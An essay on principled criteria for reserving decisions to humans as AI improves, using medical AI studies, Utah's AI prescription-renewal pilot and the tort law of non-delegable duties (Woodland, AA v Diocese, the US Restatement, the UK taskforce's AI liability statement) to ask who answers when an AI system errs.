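# Principled criteria for reserving decisions to humans as AI capability rises

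## What it means to reserve a decision to a human

A human-reserved decision is one that a rule or principle requires a human to make, even where an AI system could make it. Legal systems imposed similar restrictions long before AI. In the United States, only licensed professionals may prescribe medicines, and only the voter may choose how to vote. In tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, a party remains responsible for some duties even after hiring someone else to do the work. Most of the reasons for these restrictions date from a time when only people could do the work. As AI systems begin to match or outperform professionals, lawmakers and professional bodies have to find out which of those reasons still justify reserving decisions to humans, and which applied only because the alternatives were less skilled.

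Suppose a hospital has an AI system that outperforms its doctors at reading scans and renewing repeat prescriptions. This means that the system gets better results than they do on an agreed measure, across the cases in which the hospital will actually use it. Better results on textbook cases would not be enough if the system did worse on the elderly patients with four conditions who fill the wards. The hospital's managers want to know which decisions they may hand over to the system and which a person must still make.

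Such a hospital is partly imaginary, though less so than a year ago. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a diagnostic system that chooses its questions and tests step by step. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 highly unusual cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), but only in a controlled simulation, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026). Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) describes an earlier study that included real emergency-room data, in which a language model also beat the physicians. Results in radiology are more mixed. RadLE 2.0, a test of 200 cases from Ashoka University in India, gives points for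 confident correct answers, deducts them for confident wrong ones and scores "I don't know" as zero. Radiologists got 988.7 points out of 2,000 and the best of 16 models got 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, but on accuracy alone the best model had nearly caught up. Who is "better" therefore depends on how heavily confident mistakes are penalised, so people have to agree on the measure. General models can also be easy to mislead. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the prompt included a wrong diagnosis alongside a brain scan, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 99.6% to 44.5%. The team's own specialised model, trained to correct false premises, fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%, so the weakness looks fixable. Newer general models than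 those in these two tests are already out. Physical procedures still need clinicians, according to the clinical reference service epocrates.

### Three meanings of "this cannot be delegated"

A doctor who dislikes the hospital's new system may well object that some decisions cannot be delegated. That objection has at least three meanings, and people can easily argue for one but conclude another.

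In tort law, the holder of a non-delegable duty may have someone or something else do the work, but must ensure that it is done with care and is liable if it is not. The name is unfortunate, because the work can usually be delegated even though the duty cannot, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a case about a school swimming lesson. Suppose a hospital owes its patients a duty of this kind and sends its scans to an outside firm of radiologists. If the firm carelessly misses a tumour, the patient can sue the hospital. Ordinarily the hospital could answer that the firm was an independent contractor, not an employee, and that the firm alone was responsible for its negligence. The non-delegable duty removes that defence, but it does not stop the hospital from sending the scans out or require that a human read them.

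In licensing law, reserving an act means that only a licensed or authorised person may lawfully carry it on. Renewing a prescription is ordinarily a reserved act. Suppose the hospital's AI system renews a blood-pressure drug on its own authority, at the right dose, and the patient does well. The hospital has still broken the licensing rule, even though nobody has suffered any harm to sue over. The rule doesn't require a particular doctor's judgment, so a doctor going off shift can leave the renewals to a licensed colleague. How much an unlicensed helper may do under a licensed person's supervision is a further question, which the English courts have had to consider for legal work in the *Mazur* litigation.

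Reserving a decision to a human can also mean that one named person has to make up their own mind. The obvious case is a patient's consent to an operation. The surgeon may know far better than the patient what the operation will do, and the AI system may even predict the patient's choice better than the family could, but neither the knowledge nor the prediction amounts to consent. Similarly, a British voter who cannot get to the polling station may appoint a proxy to cast the ballot, but the voter tells the proxy which candidate to pick. Some statutes also give a discretion to a particular office-holder, who may take advice but may not simply adopt another person's answer. The requirement that a particular person decide has little to do with skill, and it has exceptions. Somebody else has to decide when a patient is unconscious, and legal systems differ over how much an office-holder's staff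 may decide in that person's name.

A rule of one kind can exist without the others. A patient needs no licence to consent, and owes nobody compensation for choosing badly. A hospital can be liable for a scan even if the law allowed anyone to read it. A state can also suspend a licensing rule while leaving liability alone, as Utah has more or less done for prescription renewals. In October 2025 the state's AI office and its licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot handles refill requests. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI to authorise renewals for twelve months, and commits the licensing division not to pursue the company for unlawful practice so long as it keeps to the terms. The agreement also preserves every legal remedy of anyone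 whom the technology harms. Utah could instead have kept the licence requirement and capped damages, which would have been equally coherent as drafting, whatever its merits.

Utah also shows that people can disagree about what is being decided, before they consider who should decide it. Doctronic's proposal describes refills as routine work that clinicians often do without contacting the patient. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and the AI may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan. The state's Medical Licensing Board still asked for a suspension because, TechTarget reported, a renewal calls for "reassessment and clinical decision-making". If the company is right, the state has handed over some paperwork, but if the board is right, it has also handed over a small judgment about side effects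 and dose that doctors used to make quickly and with little record. The hospital's managers face the same question with every task on their list, and a rule that reserves "clinical decisions" to doctors will not settle it.

### Reasons for such rules, and how to test them

Lawmakers and courts usually defend rules like these with some mixture of competence, responsibility and trust. The competence argument is that the people the rule picks out are more likely to get the decision right. The responsibility argument is that someone should bear the consequences and be answerable, meaning that they must explain and justify the decision to those it affects. Trust matters because a patient, for example, mostly cannot check a doctor's work and so needs some other reason to rely on whoever does it.

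Each of these reasons gives a possible criterion for deciding which of the hospital's decisions the AI system may make. As AI systems improve, a criterion stays useful only if it meets three conditions.

A criterion for reserving decisions to humans should be stable, meaning that its verdicts do not reverse merely because AI becomes more accurate. Letting the better decider decide fails this test. In an invented example, a hospital's doctors read 90 of 100 scans correctly and get 97 of 100 renewals right. The first version of an AI system scores 85 and 95, so the doctors keep both jobs. The next version scores 93 and 96, so the scans go to the AI. The one after that scores 95 and 98, so both jobs go to the AI. The rule stayed the same throughout, but its verdicts changed. If *h*(*d*) is how well humans do on a decision *d* and *a*(*d*) is how well the AI does, the rule reserves *d* to humans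 whenever *h*(*d*) > *a*(*d*). With human skill fixed, a rise in *a* can remove decisions from the reserved list but can never add one.

This does not refute the better-decider rule. In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and the investor Vinod Khosla argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks, including diagnosis and choosing tests, and that AI alone will probably do better than doctors working with AI. Someone who accepts that and cares only about patients' results should be glad to see the list shrink. But the rule cannot tell the hospital which decisions will still belong to a person in ten years. The definition includes the word "merely" because a stable criterion may give a different answer when patients come to want something different or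 a legislature changes a legal duty, but not because AI scores better.

The second condition is that a criterion should separate reserved from unreserved decisions without merely listing them. The verdicts of a bare list ("doctors read scans, sign renewals and break bad news") stay the same however good the AI gets, because they don't depend on accuracy. The same is true of "humans decide everything" and "humans decide nothing". But a list doesn't help when the hospital buys a system it doesn't cover, such as one that ranks patients for transplants, and it gives no reason to keep an item that somebody proposes to remove. A general phrase can have the same fault less obviously. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, the American Medical Association, the main US doctors' body, published a framework in August 2026 that includes human connection, clinical judgment and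 stewardship of the technology among the physician's enduring responsibilities. "Clinical judgment" would ordinarily cover making diagnoses and choosing tests, two of the tasks at which Emanuel and Khosla think AI has caught up. The association's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. He may be right, but the managers then need to know where the practice of medicine begins, and the phrase is useful only to someone who already knows which decisions it is meant to cover. "Human connection" is somewhat better, because one can at least ask whether a given conversation would be the same thing without a second person in it.

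Finally, a criterion should make it possible to check that a human really decided. A name on a form is weak evidence of that. The Utah agreement protects from licensing enforcement a clinician who takes part "solely by being the named prescriber" and never deals with the patient, so it provides for renewals in which a doctor supplies only a name. The hospital would want meaningful review, in which a person examines a particular AI output and has the time, information and power to change it before it takes effect. The pilot's early phase had some of this. About three months in, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations,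 according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The reviewers were Doctronic's own, the sample was small, and the company's chief executive, Matt Pavelle, said "the AI is still doing all the work", but the disagreements do suggest that someone was examining the recommendations.

That kind of evidence becomes scarcer as the system improves. Suppose the hospital's AI makes one bad renewal in a thousand and a doctor reviews two hundred a week. A doctor who checks each one carefully will find an error about once every five weeks, so their record will look almost the same as that of a doctor who clicks "approve" without reading. To tell them apart, the hospital would need a deliberate check, such as adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the doctor catches, or having the doctor write down an answer before seeing the AI's. An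 older and cruder way to check a patient's consent is to ask the patient to explain in their own words what is about to happen to them.

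## Duties that cannot be delegated in tort law

When an employee's careless work injures somebody, English law ordinarily makes both the employee and the employer liable. The employer's liability is vicarious, which means that the employer pays for the employee's wrong as a matter of public policy, though it may have done nothing wrong itself and may have owed the injured person no duty. Nobody is vicariously liable for a genuine independent contractor. If a roofer carelessly drops a slate on a passer-by, the homeowner can answer that they took care to hire a reputable roofer.

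Someone who holds a non-delegable duty can't avoid liability by showing that they delegated the work to someone else. A hospital that sent its scans to outside radiologists, for example, could not rely on that defence. The duty is stricter than the ordinary one, but it doesn't guarantee safety. The injured person still has to show that either the holder or the person who did the work was careless.

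In an early example, *Hughes v Percival* (1883), a builder working in one house carelessly cut into the wall it shared with the next, and both houses partly collapsed. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the owner who had hired the builder liable to the neighbour. Lord Blackburn accepted that the owner was free to use a builder, and to make the builder promise to reimburse him if anything went wrong, but neither step would relieve the owner of liability to the neighbour.

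### When the owner has to delegate

The House of Lords applied the same idea to workplaces in *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1938). At that time, the rule of common employment prevented an injured worker from holding the employer vicariously liable for a fellow worker's carelessness. The judges avoided the rule by holding that the employer personally owed each worker a safe system of work. If the manager ran the mine carelessly, the owner had breached its own duty, so common employment did not apply.

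In a remark that the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Woodland*, Lord Macmillan said that a mine owner may perform the duty through an employee and, "if it involves technical management and he is not himself technically qualified, must" do so. Suppose an owner who knows nothing about ventilation insists on running it himself because he alone is responsible for the miners' safety. On Lord Macmillan's view, he has misunderstood his duty and is probably breaking it. He should give the work to someone qualified, and he will be liable if that person is careless, however competent they seemed when he appointed them.

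Under this doctrine, the holder of the duty answers for the work but need not do it personally, and where skill matters the doctrine can require the holder to delegate to somebody more competent. The tort cases therefore don't support the common argument that a decision must stay with a certain person because that person is responsible for it. Lord Greene, a senior appeal judge, had already dealt with a version of that argument in *Gold v Essex County Council* (1942), a case about a hospital radiographer. He pointed out that a corporation or a board of trustees can't treat anybody, but that it can't escape liability by saying it could never have performed the obligation itself.

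The employer's duty was invented because of common employment, a doctrine Parliament abolished in 1948. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging* (1987), the House of Lords confirmed that the duty survived and also covered independent contractors. Judges have disagreed about how far to extend it. In 2009, Lord Justice Sedley urged caution about applying what he called a "palliative concept" to other relationships, according to *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort* (2015), an article critical of the doctrine of non-delegable duties.

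### The swimming lesson in Woodland

The leading modern case in England began at a public swimming pool in Basildon, Essex, on 5 July 2000. A ten-year-old girl was there with her class for a lesson during normal school hours. Her class teacher came too, but the children split into groups at the pool, and a swimming teacher took the girl's group, with a lifeguard present. The girl got into difficulties, and someone found her "hanging vertically in the water". She survived with a serious brain injury.

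The swimming teacher and the lifeguard came from Direct Swimming Services, a business run by Beryl Stopford, and were not employees of Essex County Council, which was responsible for the school. Stopford had a contract with the council to provide lessons. The girl's lawyers argued that the council owed her a non-delegable duty and was therefore liable if the teacher or lifeguard had been negligent. A High Court judge struck out that argument before trial, and the Court of Appeal agreed by two to one. The UK Supreme Court unanimously restored it in 2013. Because no court had yet established the facts, the judges decided only that the council would be liable if the teacher or lifeguard was found negligent, and sent the case back.

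Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, said that English law had no single theory of when these duties arise. He sorted the cases into two classes. One class covers hazards. If a contractor digs up a public street or carries out some "extra-hazardous" operation, whoever ordered the work is liable for the contractor's carelessness. He thought this class rested on arbitrary distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary dangers, but he did not reconsider it because a swimming lesson, though it has risks, is not extra-hazardous.

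The other class consists of protective relationships, in which the defendant has taken on a positive duty to look after someone, not just a duty to avoid hurting them. Lord Sumption found five features in these cases.

1. The claimant is a patient, a child or somebody else who is especially vulnerable or who depends on the defendant for protection from injury. He thought that prisoners and people in care homes would probably count.
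2. Before anything went wrong, the two sides already had a relationship that put the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care. From that relationship a court can infer that the defendant took on a duty to protect the claimant. It usually involves some control over the claimant, and a school's control over its pupils is considerable.
3. The claimant has no say in how the defendant performs the duty. The girl could not choose between a council employee and someone from Direct Swimming Services, and neither could her parents.
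4. The defendant has handed over a function that is an integral part of the duty, and the control over the claimant has gone with it. At the pool, the children had to do what the swimming teacher told them.
5. The contractor was careless in performing that very function. A lifeguard who stops watching the water has failed at what the school undertook to do. A lifeguard who reverses into somebody's car on the way home has not.

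The second and fourth features involve control over the claimant, not over the place where the accident happened. Lord Phillips had suggested in an earlier case that courts imposed these duties only when the defendant controlled the surroundings, but Lord Sumption disagreed. When a council hires a pool and a contractor, it may control very little of what happens there, and a parent then needs to know whether the council is still liable.

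Lord Sumption also explained why this was fair to councils. The law obliges parents to send their children to school, he noted, and parents generally know nothing about the contractors a school uses. Until fairly recently a school's own staff would have given such lessons, and the council would have been vicariously liable for their negligence. If hiring a contractor ended that liability, a council could shed a long-standing obligation to children by reorganising its budget. He accepted that parents would not normally be liable for a swimming instructor's negligence. But parents look after their children unpaid, in an intimate relationship that is hard to analyse in legal terms, whereas a school's staff and contractors are paid professionals.

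Lady Hale illustrated the point about fairness with three imaginary girls, each hurt by the same kind of carelessness in a swimming lesson. Amelia's parents pay for an expensive private school, which has promised them by contract that her lessons will be safe. Belinda goes to a large state school that employs its own swimming teachers, so her school is vicariously liable. Clara goes to a small state school that uses a contractor, and without a non-delegable duty she has no claim against her school. Lady Hale doubted that an ordinary person on the underground would see why Clara should be worse off than the other two. This is an argument about equal treatment, and it would apply equally to a proposal to make hirers vicariously liable for their contractors.

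### Providing a service and arranging one

The fourth feature matters most in practice, because a school or hospital can often say that it never undertook to do the thing that went wrong. Lord Sumption approved three earlier decisions in which that defence succeeded.

In *Myton v Woods* (1980) a council had hired a taxi firm to drive children to and from school. The council was not liable for the driver's negligence, because its duty was only to arrange and pay for transport, not to transport the children. In *A v Ministry of Defence* (2004) the Ministry had contracted with a hospital to treat soldiers and their families. The claim failed, and the trial judge found no sound basis for anyone to feel that the Army was providing this treatment rather than arranging it. In *Farraj v King's Healthcare NHS Trust* (2009) a hospital sent a tissue sample to an independent laboratory for analysis.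 The hospital was not liable for the laboratory's mistake, because it was not treating the person concerned, who was therefore not in its care.

If the same laboratory made the same mistake with a sample from a patient on the ward, the hospital might be liable. The difference depends on the responsibility the hospital took on when it accepted the patient, not on the difficulty of the analysis or the laboratory's skill.

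Someone who only arranges a service still has an ordinary duty to choose the provider carefully. Whether a school also has a non-delegable duty depends on the facts. Lord Sumption put bus drivers, theatres and zoos outside that duty. Lady Hale agreed about the zoo-keeper but thought it might cover a bus driver if the school had undertaken to provide transport and had put the driver, rather than a teacher, in charge of the pupils.

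### An Australian court goes further

Australian judges had worked out much of this before Lord Sumption, who drew heavily on them. In *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church for the Diocese* (2026), the High Court of Australia extended the doctrine to deliberate wrongs.

The claimant, known as AA, was 13 in 1969. Father Ronald Pickin, a priest of the diocese of Maitland-Newcastle in New South Wales, taught scripture at his state school. On Friday nights Pickin invited AA and other boys to the presbytery where he lived, gave them beer and cigarettes and let them play a poker machine. He sexually assaulted AA there several times. AA sued in 2024, after Pickin's death, and the trial judge awarded him A$636,480 against the diocese, mainly on the ground that it was vicariously liable.

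The High Court soon removed that ground. It held in *Bird v DP* (2024) that vicarious liability requires employment, and the diocese did not employ its priests. AA's lawyers argued instead that the diocese had breached a non-delegable duty, but a majority of the High Court had held in *New South Wales v Lepore* (2003) that no such duty could cover an intentional crime. The state's Court of Appeal followed *Lepore* and found for the diocese.

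The High Court reversed that decision in February 2026 and overruled *Lepore* on the point. *High Court expands institutional liability for historic child abuse* (Panagoda and Gorman, 2026) lists five judges in the majority, with Justices Steward and Gleeson in dissent. The majority's main objection to *Lepore* was that it made no sense. Under *Lepore*, a school was liable if a teacher carelessly let a stranger abuse a pupil, but not if the teacher abused the pupil. It could be liable if a staff member deliberately damaged a child's belongings, but not if they deliberately injured the child. Justice Edelman compared this, as the torts scholar Robert Stevens had, to a shop escaping liability for a bad tin of soup because the manufacturer poisoned it on purpose.

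The judges in *Lepore* had worried that liability for deliberate wrongs would turn schools into insurers. The three judges who wrote jointly in *AA*, led by Chief Justice Gageler, replied that a school is not liable merely because a child gets hurt on its premises. Somebody must have failed to take reasonable care, as a teacher who assaults a pupil obviously has. They also thought that institutions could reduce the risk, for instance by inspecting without warning or by forbidding teachers to see a pupil alone. Justice Gordon went further and thought the institution was responsible whether or not it had any practical way to prevent the harm.

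Six of the seven judges agreed on the test for when a non-delegable duty arises, though they applied it in quite different ways. The person who owes the duty must have undertaken the care, supervision or control of another's person or property, or be in a position that involves assuming a particular responsibility for the safety of that person or property. The test comes from a 1984 Australian case, and the UK Supreme Court quoted it with approval in *Woodland*.

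In their joint judgment, three judges compared the diocese with a school. The diocese had put Pickin in his post and expected him to get to know children, for its own religious purposes. It alone could supervise him, and it knew that children were vulnerable. The three judges concluded that it owed a duty to any child who came under a priest's care because the priest was acting, or claiming to act, as a priest, whether in a presbytery, a school or the priest's car. The duty arose only if the diocese ought to have foreseen some risk of injury. Justice Gordon thought that foreseeability was relevant only to whether the duty had been breached, not to whether it existed. She limited her decision to child parishioners in a priest's care at the presbytery.

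Justice Edelman distinguished duties the law imposes on everybody, such as the duty not to injure people carelessly, from duties people take on by what they say or do, as they do in a contract. He placed non-delegable duties in the second group, and their scope depends on what the person undertook. In his example, a school is liable when its boarding-house warden abuses a child, because it undertook to look after the children and gave the warden that task, but it would not be liable if a gardener had used the job as an opportunity to abuse a child.

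Justice Steward accepted that the abuse had happened and largely agreed with Justices Gordon and Edelman about the legal principles, but he held that the diocese had owed AA no duty. The three judges disagreed about whether a diocese that sent a priest among children had assumed responsibility for their safety.

The kind of liability also affected the damages. New South Wales caps damages for personal injury, but the cap does not apply to a person's liability for their own sexual assault, or to an employer's vicarious liability for it. The majority held that the diocese was liable for breaking its own duty, not vicariously for Pickin's crime, so the cap applied and AA's award fell by about A$300,000, to A$335,960.

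The law firm Kennedys, in *Scope of Non-Delegable Duties of Care Refined*, sees the decision as an alternative route for claims that *Bird v DP* had blocked. Law and Religion Australia's *Strict liability for abuse committed by non-employees* (2026) calls it an expansion of strict liability, meaning liability without fault. That fairly describes the diocese's position, since AA did not have to prove that the bishop had done anything wrong, although the priest's fault was still essential to the claim.

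### The American list

American courts reach many of the same results, but they start from a list of exceptions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, academics and practising lawyers, publishes Restatements, which set out judge-made law as numbered rules. Courts don't have to follow them but often do. Section 409 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, from 1965, gives the ordinary rule that someone who hires an independent contractor is not liable for physical harm the contractor causes. Sections 410 to 429 set out exceptions. A Minnesota court remarked in 1937 that the rule was important mainly as a preamble to the list of its exceptions, and Lord Sumption shared this worry in *Woodland* when he spoke of stopping the exception from "eating up the rule".

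Sections 410 to 415 concern the hirer's own negligence, such as choosing an incompetent contractor or giving bad instructions. From section 416 onwards, the hirer is liable even if it took reasonable care. These sections cover, among other things, work that is dangerous unless someone takes special precautions, work on public roads, some repairs by landlords, and safety measures that a statute requires. Section 429 is the closest to *Woodland*. It applies when people accept a service in the reasonable belief that the hirer or its employees are providing it, and American patients have relied on it to sue hospitals over emergency doctors who turned out to be contractors. In England, the trial judge in *A v Ministry of Defence* asked a similar question about what soldiers' families believed, but Lord Sumption's five features concern what the institution took on and do not mention belief.

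The California Supreme Court's decision in *Maloney v Rath* (1968) shows how far the American list extends beyond protective relationships. The defendant hit another car when her brakes failed. She had not been careless, but a mechanic had badly overhauled the brakes a few months before. The court refused to make drivers liable for every brake failure, but it held that the duty to keep brakes in working order was non-delegable, so the driver was liable for the mechanic's negligence. Chief Justice Roger Traynor relied on two of the Restatement's exceptions, which cover equipment used in activities that threaten serious injury and precautions required by statute. He saw the purpose as ensuring that the victim of somebody's negligence could recover from the person whose activity had caused the harm.

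Very few drivers could overhaul their own brakes, and the roads would be more dangerous if they tried. The court plainly expected the defendant to go to a mechanic, just as Lord Macmillan expected the mine owner to appoint a manager. But the defendant and the other driver were strangers. She had not taken him into her care, and he was no more vulnerable than anyone else on the road, so the case has little in common with one about a swimming lesson. Lord Sumption's scheme would have to classify it with the hazard cases.

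The Restatement (Third), which reached this subject in 2012, keeps a general rule and a list of exceptions but describes the exceptions more openly. It classes the hirer's liability as vicarious and treats "non-delegable duty" as a label for that result. The High Court of Australia holds instead that the party with the duty is directly liable for breaching its own duty. Someone injured by a careless contractor will often recover the same damages under either view, though AA did not.

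### Whether the cases rest on a principle

Glanville Williams, a Welsh legal scholar, attacked the whole doctrine of non-delegable duties in a 1956 article, "Liability for Independent Contractors". He complained that judges called duties non-delegable without explaining why. He also thought the policy was wrong, because liability should rest with the person at fault, contractors were often far richer than the people who hired them, and the occasional bankrupt contractor was not a serious enough problem to justify such complicated rules.

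Lord Sumption called the first complaint unfair because he thought the facts the judges were discussing made it reasonably clear why the duty could not be delegated, and the later Australian cases had spelled out the reasons. In the same UK Supreme Court judgment, Lady Hale answered the complaint about policy by pointing out that large organisations now outsource work to much poorer contractors with little or no insurance, so an injured person who can sue only the contractor may get nothing. She seems right, since Williams's argument depended on who was likely to have money in 1956, and a homeowner who hires a prosperous builder is not much like a council that hires a one-woman swimming business.

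Lord Sumption's own reply is less satisfying. He lists five features that the successful claimants had in common, but the list doesn't show why those features should make a defendant liable for a contractor. He gives reasons only in later remarks, where he says that parents cannot choose the contractor and that councils used to do the work themselves. Those are good reasons, but they are reasons of policy, and several are about outsourcing in general.

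Vulnerability only partly explains why some duties cannot be delegated. Justice Edelman called it a slippery concept and pointed out that a stranger has no duty to help a small child across a road, however vulnerable the child is. But a stranger who knows that the child trusts them and calls the child across must take care over when they call. The child is equally vulnerable in both cases, but in the second the stranger has taken charge. The courts have also stretched the word, as in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994), where the "vulnerable" party was a company whose stored goods had been damaged by a fire.

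Control is a better criterion, at least if it means control over the person who gets hurt, because it explains the duties of schools, hospitals and prisons. But judges have used the word in at least two senses, and in *Burnie* they meant control over the premises where the fire started. In *Commonwealth v Introvigne* (1982), an Australian school case, the federal government was liable for staff whom it had no power to direct.

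That leaves assumed responsibility, which decides most of the hard cases. If it is a fact about what an institution undertook, as Justice Edelman says, an institution ought to be able to limit it by saying clearly that it only arranges swimming lessons and does not provide them. It is hard to believe that a court would excuse a state school on that basis. Lord Sumption wrote of "imputing" the duty to schools, and only so far as that would be fair, just and reasonable, which is not the ordinary test of what someone has promised. *Liability for Independent Contractors in Contract and Tort* argues that the phrase "assumed responsibility" does not help. It says there is a case for making businesses and public bodies vicariously liable for their contractors now that they outsource so much, and that judges should address that question directly instead of relying on unconvincing comparisons with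 contracts.

The article is persuasive about the phrase, but the protective cases still share a reason that does not apply to most hirings. An institution takes charge of someone who can't easily look after their own interests and has no say in who will do the work. The institution chooses the contractor, and is much better placed than a child or a patient to check the contractor, insist on insurance and bear the loss if the choice turns out badly. This reason explains *Woodland* and probably *AA*. It does not explain the cases about the collapsed houses and the Californian brakes, which are better understood as applying rules about dangerous activities.

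Basing the duty on the claimant's dependence is also hard to reconcile with *A v Ministry of Defence*. The claim arose after Britain had closed its military hospitals in Germany and transferred the work to local German ones. The soldiers' families were presumably as dependent on the Army's arrangements as before, with no more choice of doctor. A rule based on dependence would have protected them, but the courts asked what the Ministry had undertaken to provide, and by then it had stopped providing hospital treatment.

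## Non-delegable duties when the work is done by AI

English courts have decided very few cases about harm done by AI, so the fullest guide to how they would apply the law is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. The taskforce is a government-backed group chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. The statement does not bind any court, and its drafters warned readers not to rely on it in particular circumstances, according to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026). Judges will probably still pay attention to it. They have followed the taskforce's earlier conclusions about cryptocurrency, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026).

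If the hospital's AI system misses a tumour, the drafters' view is that the hospital is not vicariously liable for the system in the way it is for its employed doctors. An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot commit a wrong for which the hospital would have to pay. The hospital can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the system carelessly, as the barrister Anirudh Mandagere explains in *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026). A radiographer who uploads the wrong patient's scan would be a simple example.

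The consultation draft did not cover cases where no employee has been careless. The final statement adds a discussion of non-delegable duties. In its main example, an NHS trust (the public body that runs a hospital) buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the healthcare it has taken responsibility for providing. The trust could be liable even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*.

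This assumes that hospitals owe patients a non-delegable duty. The UK Supreme Court treated that as a standard example in *Woodland*, but the case was about a swimming lesson, so the remark was not necessary to the decision and does not strictly bind later courts. Appeal judges have been making similar remarks since *Gold* in 1942, as Mondaq's *Medical Law Briefing December 2021* (2021) points out. A trust that contested the duty today would probably lose.

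Once it has paid the patient, the trust can try to recover some of the money from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which allows a party liable for damage to claim a share from anyone else liable for the same damage. The trust therefore has to show that the developer is liable too, which may be difficult. The drafters thought that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the supply chain, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* (2026). They also thought that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. To avoid depending on this argument, a trust can require the developer to reimburse it under their contract, as Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) recommends.

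### The missing negligent contractor

Most of Lord Sumption's five features fit the hospital easily. The patient is ill and depends on the hospital, was in its care before the scan, and had no say in whether a radiologist or a program would read it. Reading the scan is part of the care the hospital undertook to provide. The program does not take charge of the patient as the swimming teacher took charge of the children, but neither does an outside radiologist who never meets the patient.

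The difficulty is the fifth feature, which *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) takes to require negligence by whoever took over the work. A program owes nobody a duty and cannot be negligent. If a court applied the requirement literally, a patient could recover from the hospital when a contract radiologist carelessly missed a tumour, but would have to identify a careless human if the program had missed it. The taskforce's example partly avoids the problem, because a trust that blames the developer assumes that the developer did something wrong. The harder case is a well-built and well-tested tool that misses an obvious tumour, which is a small instance of what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

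A court could insist on finding a negligent human. The most likely candidate is the developer, who may owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that its tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. Since nobody wrote the rule that failed, the court would look at the developer's training data and testing. The developer could not easily argue that the AI's own choice broke the chain of causation. The drafters compare an autonomous AI to a child, whose limited autonomy does not usually break the chain, as Mandagere explains. But if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict, the negligence claim may fail, and on this approach the patient would then get nothing from the hospital either.

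Another, older objection is that a developer that sells a hospital a program looks more like a toolmaker than a firm of radiologists. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a chip flew off a badly made metal tool and injured a fitter's eye. The House of Lords held that his employer, which had bought the tool from a reputable supplier, was not liable for the manufacturer's carelessness, even though an employer's duty to its workers is non-delegable. Parliament reversed that result for employees in 1969, so an employer is now liable if a defect in its equipment was somebody else's fault, even if nobody can identify whose. Patients have no equivalent Act, so a trust could argue that it bought a tool and delegated nothing. That argument seems strong for software that sharpens an image before a radiologist looks at it, but much weaker for a system that reaches the diagnosis by itself, because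 the trust is then using it in place of a radiologist.

Alternatively, a court could judge the AI's report as if a radiologist had written it, and ask whether a competent radiologist could have missed that tumour. The patient's lawyers would not need to examine the program or its training. This would also satisfy Lady Hale's concern about equal treatment, because a patient whose scan went to the AI would be no worse off than one whose scan went to a doctor.

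Holding an AI to the standard of a competent radiologist could be awkward for a hospital whose AI is better than its doctors, because the two may make different kinds of mistakes. In an invented example, radiologists miss 10 tumours in every 1,000 scans, and two of those misses are careless. The AI misses only five, but four of them are tumours that any competent radiologist would have seen. Switching to the AI halves the hospital's errors but doubles the number of patients it has to compensate. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), expected patients to complain that they were among those who would have done better with a human. That seems a fair reason to compensate the four patients, since they did lose by the change, though it is a poor reason to go back to the radiologists.

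The last possibility is to treat the AI as a defective product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which can make a producer liable even if nobody was negligent. But the Act covers goods, and the drafters thought that pure software and AI supplied as a service would mostly fall outside it. Clyde & Co suggests that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product while a chatbot that a doctor consults might not, although the difference wouldn't matter to a patient harmed by a wrong answer. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the definition of a product. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims, wants ministers to bring AI tools within the Act because doctors could otherwise become a "liability sink" for the tools' mistakes, according to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*.

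Product liability would give the patient a claim against the producer, which helps if the hospital is not liable, but the court would still need a standard for judging the tool. The Act defines a defect by the safety that people are generally entitled to expect. If a producer sells a tool as finding 95% of tumours, one missed tumour does not obviously make it defective. To decide whether a particular miss shows a defect, the court may have to compare the tool with a competent radiologist or with rival tools.

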